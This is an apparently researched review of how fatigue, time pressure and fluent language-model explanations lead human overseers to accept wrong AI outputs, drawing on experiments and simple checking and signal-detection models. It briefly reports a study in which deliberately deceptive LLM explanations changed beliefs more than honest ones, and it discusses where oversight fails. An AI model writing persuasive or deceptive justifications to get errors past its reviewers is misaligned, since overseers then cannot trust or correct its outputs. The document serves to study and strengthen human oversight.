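# Fatigue, time pressure and the acceptance of wrong AI explanations by human overseers

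## How an overseer comes to accept a wrong explanation

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for people to oversee high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that many fields now regard these overseers as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Language models complicate the job because they can write a clear, assured justification for a wrong output as easily as for a right one.

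Suppose a reviewer at a school authority is in the ninth hour of a shift, checking a model's predictions of which pupils will pass a course. The model predicts that the next pupil, a 17-year-old, will pass. Four paragraphs below the prediction give the reasons: no failed classes, two absences, five to ten hours of study a week and plans for university. The text concludes that "the student is well-positioned to pass the class". But the pupil is failing. This term's marks would show it, but they are in another system, and the reviewer must press "accept" or "reject" before opening the next file.

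The reviewer and the bad marks are fictional, but the explanation is real. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it for an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o predicted correctly on about two in three of the student records, and it explained its wrong predictions using the same prompts as its correct ones. Every fact in the explanation's four paragraphs matches the pupil's record, so a reviewer who compares the two will find no discrepancy.

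The reviewer is an overseer, meaning a person who must accept, correct or reject an AI system's output or proposed action. An explanation is the text a model gives to support its output, whether or not it reflects how the model got there. Checking means comparing the output with evidence other than the model's own explanation. The reviewer can check this output by opening the marks, but not by rereading the four paragraphs, however carefully. Pressing "accept" on this file would be a false acceptance, which means accepting a wrong output. A false rejection means rejecting a correct output.

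Reliance is how often a person follows AI advice, right or wrong. It is easy to measure. Marusich and colleagues, for example, used the share of trials on which a participant accepted the AI's prediction. But the rate alone is not very informative, because it rises whether a person accepts more good outputs, more bad ones, or both. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking mathematically, finds that a general readiness to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. The problem is overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says is commonly defined as adopting an output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not.

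Research on older automation treats this failure as a form of automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's advice in place of one's own search for evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the standard definition, which separates omission errors (missing a problem because the machine failed to flag it) from commission errors (following a machine's wrong recommendation). A false acceptance is a commission error, whether or not the recommendation comes with an explanation.

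Commission errors can be very common even when a wrong suggestion comes with no written explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms beside a suggested diagnostic category, with no argument for it. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review says it is plausible that fluent, confident text makes the problem worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

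### Five states that pass for tiredness

Someone who says that a reviewer was "tired" may mean any of five conditions, and each of them can occur without the other four.

Fatigue is reduced capacity to work caused by sleep loss, time of day or long hours. A radiologist who gets up at four in the morning to read a single head scan can be fatigued even with no deadline and nothing else to attend to.

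A vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they spend on a monitoring task, and it affects rested people too. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

Overseers are under time pressure when they have less time for a decision than careful checking takes. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to review an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, with a sample solution for reference. This left less than 15 seconds per answer, however well rested the participants were. Content moderators can have even less time. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's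 data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes operators who must assess flagged material within seconds.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its competing tasks place on attention and working memory. A clinician who reads an AI report at mid-morning while following two other patients and a phone call is under load even if the report isn't urgent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experimental studies, finds that complacency about automation occurs in this situation, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Load can also come from the oversight itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that authorising an AI agent's actions while keeping track of a many-step plan as it runs imposes a load that is not comparable to that of judging a search result.

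Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt that recurs and seldom matters. A programmer whose coding agent has asked for permission two hundred times, always for something harmless, may approve the next request unread, even when rested and unhurried. Habituation is easily confused with a vigilance decrement, which develops over a single watch, but it can build up over weeks of short, well-spaced decisions. Sterz and colleagues mention a related effect, "learned carelessness", which can develop when a reliable system has run for some time without any bad consequence.

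The school reviewer could easily be in all five states at once, which is partly why observing people at work rarely shows which state led them to accept a wrong explanation. The cause still matters because neither rest nor a longer time limit will help a programmer who has stopped reading the prompts. Sterz and colleagues distinguish exhaustion from time pressure conceptually. In their account, an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Exhaustion reduces self-control and knowledge. Time pressure reduces knowledge and, in extreme cases where the overseer has only a split second to override, also removes the power to change the outcome.

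### A simple model of false acceptance

An overseer can let a wrong output through by not checking it, or by checking it and missing the error. Let *c* be the chance that the overseer checks, *d* the chance that a check exposes the error, and *a* the chance of accepting an output unchecked. Then the chance of a false acceptance is

(1 − *c*)*a* + *c*(1 − *d*)

where (1 − *c*)*a* covers the wrong outputs that nobody checked and *c*(1 − *d*) the checks that failed.

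Suppose that a check exposes nine errors in ten (*d* = 0.9) and that the overseer accepts 95% of unchecked outputs (*a* = 0.95). An overseer who checks 80% of the time has a false acceptance rate of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27. If the same person checks only half the time, the rate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.525. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. False acceptance nearly doubles because the overseer checks less often, even though each check is as effective as before. In a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 5% are wrong (a prevalence of 5%), about 26 errors would get through instead of 13 or 14.

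Worse checks have a similar effect. If *c* stays at 0.8 and *d* drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the rate is 0.51. A manager who only counted how often reviewers opened the underlying records would not notice the change.

This is a problem for research because many experiments measure checking by its outward signs. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, used the time participants spent on each level of information, their clicks and the number of pages they visited. These measures mainly concern *c*. They matter because, as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes, people who verify more tend to make fewer commission errors. But it also points to "looking-but-not-seeing" errors, which are failures of *d* in which participants followed wrong advice after opening enough information to see that it was wrong.

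An explanation could affect all three quantities. It might lower *c* if four orderly paragraphs give the impression that somebody has already looked into the case. It might lower *d* by directing the reviewer to the evidence it cites, for example if the reviewer compared the pupil's explanation with the pupil's record and stopped there. It might also raise *a*, which matters more when people check less. Raising *a* from 0.95 to 1 adds 1 percentage point to false acceptance when *c* is 0.8, and 2.5 points when *c* is 0.5.

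The model assumes that an overseer who finds an error will reject the output, which is not always true. The EDPS describes operators who hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, and recalls that some local managers in Poland's public employment service discouraged or forbade overrides of a profiling algorithm. The formula also doesn't account for correct outputs, so an overseer who rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero despite being useless.

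### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people tell signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for human oversight of AI. The theory uses a person's judgments of both right and wrong outputs to derive two measures. Sensitivity is how well the person tells right outputs from wrong ones, and the criterion is how readily the person accepts outputs.

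A reviewer might at first accept 95% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, then some weeks later accept 45% of the wrong ones. The reviewer may have become more willing to accept any output (a changed criterion) or worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones (lost sensitivity). Distinguishing the two requires knowing how the acceptance rate for right outputs has changed.

| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
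|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Later, more lenient | 98% | 45% | 2.18 | −0.96 |
| Later, less discerning | 95% | 45% | 1.77 | −0.76 |

The last two columns use the standard formulas. Sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and the criterion is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of right outputs accepted, *F* is the share of wrong outputs accepted, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A lower criterion means the reviewer accepts more readily. (Textbooks call these measures *d′* and *c*, which are unrelated to the *d* and *c* of the checking formula.) The lenient reviewer can still tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before, but accepts both more readily. The less discerning reviewer has become worse at telling them apart, and also has a somewhat lower criterion because this person accepts more outputs overall.

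Leniency and lost sensitivity call for different remedies. For a lenient reviewer, one would look at whatever rewards acceptance, such as the productivity targets for quick acceptance that Gaube and colleagues list among the obstacles to oversight. The EDPS gives the extreme example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that recovered supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019. Its performance targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. More rest would have done little to correct this. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity may need more time, more rest or better evidence, and telling them to be stricter would mostly replace false acceptances with false rejections.

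A strict criterion is not always better. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the strength of evidence an overseer should require before calling an output wrong equals the odds that an output is right, multiplied by the stakes of a needless correction and divided by the stakes of a missed error. If one output in twenty is wrong, the odds are 19 to 1, so a missed error has to matter at least 19 times as much as a needless correction before the overseer should call an output wrong whenever the evidence points even slightly that way. On this view, overseers over-rely on the AI when their criterion is too lenient for the stakes.

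Measured rates can look much poorer than those in the table. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid's recommended manoeuvre on 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, a sensitivity of roughly 0.5. They did notice some of the aid's errors, though the 56.6% rests on only eight error trials per person. Rare errors always leave few trials from which to estimate this rate. For example, a reviewer who has seen four wrong outputs and accepted none has an observed rate of zero, for which the formulas have no finite value. The usual correction adds a half to the count and one to the total, which changes the rate to 10%.

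Some evidence suggests that AI advice can shift people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than those who had no AI help. The criterion shifted by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when an explanation and cues about uncertainty were added, while sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. This criterion measured readiness to say that the theme was present, which is not quite the same as readiness to accept the AI's answer, so the study supports a claim about false acceptance only indirectly.

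### The argument for changing shifts and workloads

The case for protecting overseers from tiredness and haste, as a defence against wrong explanations, comes down to four steps:

1. Explanations raise acceptance of wrong outputs.
2. Impaired states reduce checking or its quality.
3. So impaired overseers accept more wrong explanations.
4. So changes to shifts and workload will reduce the harm.

Some sources already treat parts of this as fact. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, write that people using imperfect decision support are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and they are at the end of their shift. The EDPS likewise advises organisations to provide healthy working hours and enough time for review. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight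 in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes using measurements of the working environment to predict when human review will get worse, but presents that link as a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result.

Marusich and colleagues found that participants followed GPT-4o's predictions more often when it explained them, including when the predictions were wrong. However, the participants were ordinary online volunteers, and the study did not test them under fatigue or time pressure.

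The claim about impaired states has to hold for each state separately. In the most direct experiment on sleep loss, tired operators accepted a wrong machine diagnosis less often than rested ones, which casts some doubt on the claim for fatigue.

Impaired overseers may check less without accepting more wrong outputs, because acceptance also depends on how they treat the outputs they don't check. Suppose an overseer's checking falls from 80% to 50% of outputs, but the overseer, aware of being impaired, now accepts only 45% of unchecked outputs instead of 95%. If the overseer still accepts 10% of the wrong outputs they check, the false acceptance rate is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.275, compared with 0.27 before. However, the overseer also rejects more right outputs. Even if impaired people do accept more wrong outputs, they might do so whether or not an explanation is included, in which case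 impairment has not made the explanations more persuasive. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment has to compare impaired and unimpaired people both with and without explanations.

The practical conclusion also assumes that relieving one state, such as fatigue, does not bring on another, such as time pressure. A reviewer who has 480 files to check in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each. Shortening the shift to six hours to reduce fatigue, without reducing the number of files, leaves 45 seconds for each and so increases the time pressure.

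## What explanations do to reviewers who are not known to be impaired

In most experiments with language models, people accept more of a model's outputs when the model explains them. There is less evidence that they accept more *wrong* outputs, and this effect seems to depend on whether the reader can check the explanation's claims. So step 1 of the argument holds for some explanations and some readers, but not in general.

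A fair test compares people who see only a recommendation with people who see the same recommendation plus an explanation, and it counts right and wrong outputs separately. Without the recommendation-only group, the effect of the explanation can't be separated from the effect of the advice itself, which was very strong in the mammography experiment. The participants in the studies below were online volunteers, students and professionals. Some may well have been short of sleep, but the studies did not compare tired people with rested ones.

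### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues ran a clean version of this comparison. Their 320 participants each looked at 20 records and judged either whether pupils would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The rest also saw an explanation, which GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right, which overseers at work seldom do.

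Reliance differed significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.03), but accuracy did not (p = 0.44). The researchers expected reliance to rise as the explanations became more persuasive, but only the neutral explanation raised it significantly above the level for a bare prediction (p = 0.03). The increase with the mildly persuasive explanation fell just short of significance, and reliance declined with the extremely persuasive one, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. An organisation therefore can't count on a neutral tone in its model's explanations to protect its reviewers.

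It may seem odd that people followed GPT-4o more often without becoming more accurate, since it was right about 70% of the time. The answer depends on which predictions they followed. If *p* is the share of predictions that are right, and acceptance rises by *R* points for right predictions and *W* points for wrong ones, accuracy changes by

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*

If acceptance of right and wrong predictions both rose by 5 points, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. With 1,600 decisions per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the experiment would usually fail to detect a gain that small. For accuracy to stay exactly level, acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. The flat accuracy is therefore consistent with either a general rise in acceptance or a loss of discernment.

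Marusich and colleagues did split the trials into right and wrong predictions, and found that reliance on wrong ones had risen as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. This result bears most directly on step 1, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned before they saw the data. They also found, again in exploratory analysis, that people took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, and that the extra time did not make them more accurate.

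### Answers the reader cannot check

Those participants could at least compare the explanation with the record. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) set out to study readers who could not check the answer at all. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. These participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct verdict.

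The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw a one-sided argument for it, which another model had written afterwards. A third saw R1's reasoning trace, the raw text of its intermediate steps, and a fourth saw a summary of that trace. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer. Participants judged 57.3% of answers correct when they saw the answer alone and 66.0% when they also saw a one-sided argument.

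| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

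The first three columns of figures come from the paper, and the last two apply the standard formulas to its acceptance rates. The figures don't fit the paper's summary very well. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but the traces increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The paper also describes arguments for and against as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone. The summaries did this too, by a smaller margin. One-sided arguments made participants more lenient, as the paper says, but also somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, from a baseline close to guessing.

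Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is different from false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that were accepted. One-sided arguments score better on false trust than no explanation (43.9% against 47.3%), although people who saw them accepted more wrong answers, because acceptance of right answers rose by more. For example, given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones with no explanation, people accept about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so 54 of the 114 accepted answers are wrong. With a one-sided argument they accept about 74 and 58, so 58 of 132 are wrong.

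That share may matter most to someone who has to use the accepted answers, but it is a poor measure of how well an overseer catches errors, and it changes with the proportion of answers that are wrong. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, false trust would drop to about 4.5% with no explanation and 4.0% with a one-sided argument, even though the overseer would still miss the same proportion of errors.

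The experiment is also too small to settle much about wrong answers. With 25 people and four wrong answers each, every condition has at most 100 judgements, and the difference between two conditions has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, and arguments for and against lowered it by 7.3 points, or about seven judgements. Even the 11.1-point difference between those two conditions is within the margin. The true margin is probably wider, since four judgements from one person are not independent and half the problems were the same for everyone. To have a good chance of detecting a 4-point rise, an experiment would need around 2,700 independent judgements of wrong answers per condition.

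A study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine* gives a clearer result for lay people. Participants diagnosed skin lesions from pictures, with various kinds of AI help. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a wrong AI diagnosis reduced lay participants' accuracy by 14.6% when it came alone and by 21.1% when a language model explained it. Correct diagnoses also helped them more when they came with an explanation. Lay participants often became more confident after reading an explanation, whether or not the AI was right. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay participants found explanations more convincing when the text was vague or generic.

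### Screening real applications

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment on a task closer to professional review than judging a stranger's exam prospects or a picture of a rash. It took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises and has to screen out roughly half of its applicants before outside judges read the rest. The evaluators, 72 people connected with the programme and 156 students, made 3,002 decisions on 48 applications to a health challenge. Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions: unaided, with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

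Evaluators who had not seen GPT-4's advice agreed with it on 54% of decisions. Agreement rose to 73% with bare recommendations and 75% with explained ones. The recommendation alone accounted for 19 of the 21 extra points, but in an experiment that compared only unaided and explained screening, all 21 would have appeared to come from the explanation.

Explanations had a small effect on average but a larger one on subjective criteria. MIT Solve's staff regard three of their five screening criteria as objective, such as whether a product has reached the prototype stage, and two as subjective, such as whether an application is good enough to deserve an outside judge's time. When GPT-4 advised rejection on an objective criterion, evaluators became about 20 percentage points more likely to reject, with or without a rationale. When it advised rejection on a subjective criterion, rejections rose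 by 20.3 points without a rationale and by 31.8 with one (p = 0.006 for the difference). Evaluators connected with the programme were as susceptible to this as the students.

These figures measure reliance. A false acceptance here would mostly mean following GPT-4's recommendation to reject a good application. To find out how often that happened, the researchers used outside judges' ratings as the standard of quality.

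Accounts of the study differ on how the three conditions compared by that standard. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier draft, reports that evaluators given bare recommendations selected better applications than either unaided evaluators or those who also saw rationales. In the abstract of the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening. A newer version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, again reports that bare recommendations improved decisions and explanations did not. It adds that explanations led evaluators to follow advice to reject in particular, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning rejections of applications that the experts would have let through. In all three accounts,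 adding a rationale did not improve selection over a bare recommendation, which is the safest conclusion to draw from the study.

The experiment cannot show how load or time pressure affects reviewers, because Lane and colleagues varied neither. The draft calls screening cognitively demanding, but evaluators had the same countdown of two and a half minutes per application in all three conditions, and they took about equally long in each. The rationales do look rather long for that countdown. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words for each of five criteria, and a person who reads 240 words a minute would need more than four minutes to read them all, before opening the application.

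### Deceptive explanations and cited sources

In the experiments described so far, when a model was wrong, its explanation supported the answer it had given. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that a model had written to mislead. Across 11,780 judgements by 589 participants, the deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than accurate and honest ones did. One possible reason is that an honest explanation is limited to the facts, while a deceptive one can include whatever would be most convincing. The result matters for overseers who might face a model that is trying to deceive them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary errors, where the explanation has not been selected for its power to deceive.

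However, an explanation can mislead without deception. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent) from its faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its output) and its utility (whether it helps people with their task). An explanation can be highly plausible but neither faithful nor useful. Readers are unlikely to notice this, because they can judge only plausibility from the text alone.

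Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, which found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had people answer general knowledge questions with a language model's help. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and inconsistencies in the model's text reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Readers can check an answer against a source, and they can recognise a contradiction as a warning without outside knowledge.

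### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The main reply to these findings is that the experiments have mostly tested explanations that did not help people check the AI's answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues developed this view after noticing a pattern in earlier studies. Some studies used easy tasks, such as telling whether a film review was positive or negative, which people could do just as easily themselves. Others used hard tasks, but the explanation was often as difficult to understand as the task was to do. The explanations saved the reader no work in either case, so it is not surprising that overreliance did not fall. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking substantially easier than doing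 the task.

As a rough calculation, a check is worth making if it takes less time than the chance that the output is wrong, times the chance that the check exposes the error, times the harm of a missed error, measured in lost working time. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, a check exposes nine errors in ten, and a missed error is as bad as losing an hour of work. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 60 = 2.7 minutes. A reviewer who would need ten minutes to redo the task will accept the output unchecked, and will still do so if given an explanation that takes ten minutes to verify. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute, perhaps by pointing to the one entry in the file that settles the question, makes checking worthwhile.

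Several of the results above fit this account. Cited sources make an answer easier to check, and they reduced reliance on wrong answers. In the MIT Solve experiment, an evaluator given the rationale that a product has no prototype knows which part of the application to check, but one told only that the application is not good enough does not. It was for the second kind of question that rationales increased reliance. In the mouse-tracking data, which also fit this account, evaluators who clicked around an application more were more likely to overrule an explained rejection on objective grounds. But the disagreement may have caused the clicks, since someone who already doubts the advice has a reason to look further.

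Arguments for and against an answer could work similarly, because the case against can show the reader which step to inspect. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, such arguments helped most on problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, where 64.0% of verdicts were correct, compared with 47.4% with the answer alone. When participants said they could solve a problem at once, they had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, and on these problems the model's answer alone gave the best results. These subgroups are even smaller than the groups in the main comparison, so the pattern justifies little more than a larger experiment.

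Expertise should matter too, because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know. DHInsights reports that physicians in the skin disease study resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement, and that their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Their diagnoses were not significantly more or less accurate with explanations than with the AI's answer alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit among radiologists, who saw a model's diagnoses in several formats. Step-by-step explanations gave better results than diagnoses with no explanation, by 7.2% (p = 0.040), and than a list of alternative diagnoses, by 9.7% (p = 0.004). The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Unlike members of the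 public, radiologists can check each step against the case.

Expertise does not guarantee this, however. On matters of opinion, the people connected with MIT Solve were as easily swayed as the students.

Explanations can also have little effect on acceptance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave nurses and shift planners a tool that suggested changes to a rota, each with a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". The planners liked the reasons, but these had no significant effect on whether they accepted a suggestion. Each reason came directly from the calculation behind the suggestion, so it was faithful in Sun's sense, and a planner could check it against the rota on the same screen. A null result cannot rule out a modest effect, but this one suggests that the long, fluent rationales in the other experiments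 are not typical of all explanations.

The weak point of the cost-benefit account is that reviewers have to estimate the benefit of checking themselves, and the explanation may distort their estimate. Suppose a well-written rationale cuts the time a check takes to one minute, but also leads the reviewer to think that only 1% of such outputs are wrong. By the reviewer's estimate, the expected benefit of the check is now 0.01 × 0.9 × 60 = 0.54 minutes, so even a one-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. Whether an explanation makes checking more or less likely therefore depends on which changes more, the time a check takes or the apparent need for it.

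When participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time. Their impression was little evidence that the answer was right, since 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers. This impression was a useful warning, because most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. As a result, 66.7% of the participants' verdicts were correct when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful.

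## Time pressure

Checking an explanation takes time, so a deadline could lead people to accept more wrong ones. In several experiments, hurried people did follow advice more often. There is much less evidence that they accept more *wrong* advice, and the clearest comes from a single experiment with logic puzzles. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance on outside tools as robust enough to validate a new measure of reliance, which should give higher scores to programmers who have one hour to build a web application with AI tools than to those who have four. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as mixed.

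In the checking model, a deadline could lower *c*, because the reviewer skips some checks, or *d*, because they cut each check short. It could also make people settle for the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Adjusting away from that answer takes effort, and people may stop sooner when they are short of time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, believe that an AI recommendation acts as an anchor. If so, it should matter a great deal whether the reviewer sees the recommendation before or after forming a view.

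In a luggage-screening experiment, time pressure changed how people searched and made them less accurate. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images, which they uncovered bit by bit with a mouse. Some had ten seconds per bag and others had five. The five-second group uncovered less of each weapon-free bag before answering. They uncovered about as much of the bags with weapons as the ten-second group did, but they moved faster and missed more weapons. Overall accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, and sensitivity was 2.81 and 1.96.

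For half of the bags, participants also saw a bare machine recommendation that was right 85% of the time. The deadline made checks worse, but the hurried group did not rely on the recommendation more than the others did. They had little reason to, since participants were right 88.3% of the time without it.

### A limit on each item or a quota for the day

Suppose a reviewer has an hour to judge 60 outputs, of which 50 are easy and ten are difficult. A limit of one minute per output allows at most a minute for each difficult one. If the reviewer only has to meet a quota of 60 an hour, they can spend 30 seconds on each easy output and three and a half minutes on each difficult one.

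The freedom to spend more time on difficult outputs only helps a reviewer who can tell which ones are difficult, and a fluent explanation may make a difficult output look easy. Under a quota, every extra minute spent on one output also leaves less time for the rest, so someone who checks carefully in the morning may have to rush all afternoon.

Most of the experiments here set a time limit for each item. At work, time pressure more often comes from volume, as it does for content moderators with quotas. Rosbach and colleagues note that their own ten-second countdown may not produce the behaviour seen in a real laboratory, where pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting.

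### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Swaroop and colleagues asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens with advice from an AI. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants had everything they needed to check the advice. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line explanation that was easy to verify, naming an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

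Some participants saw this advice together with the puzzle. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A third group received a random mix of advice before answering, advice after answering and no advice, and a fourth group worked without AI. Everyone who received advice also received the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure made the explanations more persuasive. Testing that requires varying both the pressure and the explanations, as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) does.

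Participants under time pressure saw two clocks, one for the session and one that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could keep working. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance by how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. When advice came first, overreliance was 0.51 without clocks and 0.56 with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). However, people kept working fast after a timed block ended, so the untimed blocks were a poor comparison. The second experiment kept each of 316 people in one condition for 20 minutes. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people without time pressure and the second is for people with it.

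| AI advice | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Before own answer | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| After own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) when people saw the AI's advice before answering. It raised overreliance by 8 points when they saw the advice after giving their own answer, an increase Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. Overreliance did not rise when the two orders were mixed.

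Accuracy hardly changed because only 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so an 18-point rise in overreliance affected about seven puzzles in 100. A second-best medicine also still earned half a point. Overreliance here is not quite the same as false acceptance, since half of the flawed recommendations were correct but second-best medicines, and accepting one of those to save half a minute is a minor mistake.

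Under time pressure, the number of errors rises more than the error rate. At the average speeds in the table, an unhurried participant who saw advice first would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes and follow two or three flawed recommendations. A hurried one would finish about 29 puzzles and follow about seven flawed recommendations. A manager would see nearly twice the output at almost the same accuracy, and might not notice that the number of flawed recommendations followed had more than doubled.

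Asking for the person's own answer first seems to offer some protection, though it takes longer (55 seconds per puzzle under pressure, compared with 41). This is consistent with earlier work by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, in which participants also answered before seeing the AI's advice. Having less time for the first answer did not consistently raise their reliance on the AI, and having less time to reconsider usually lowered it. This could be because participants anchored on their own first answers.

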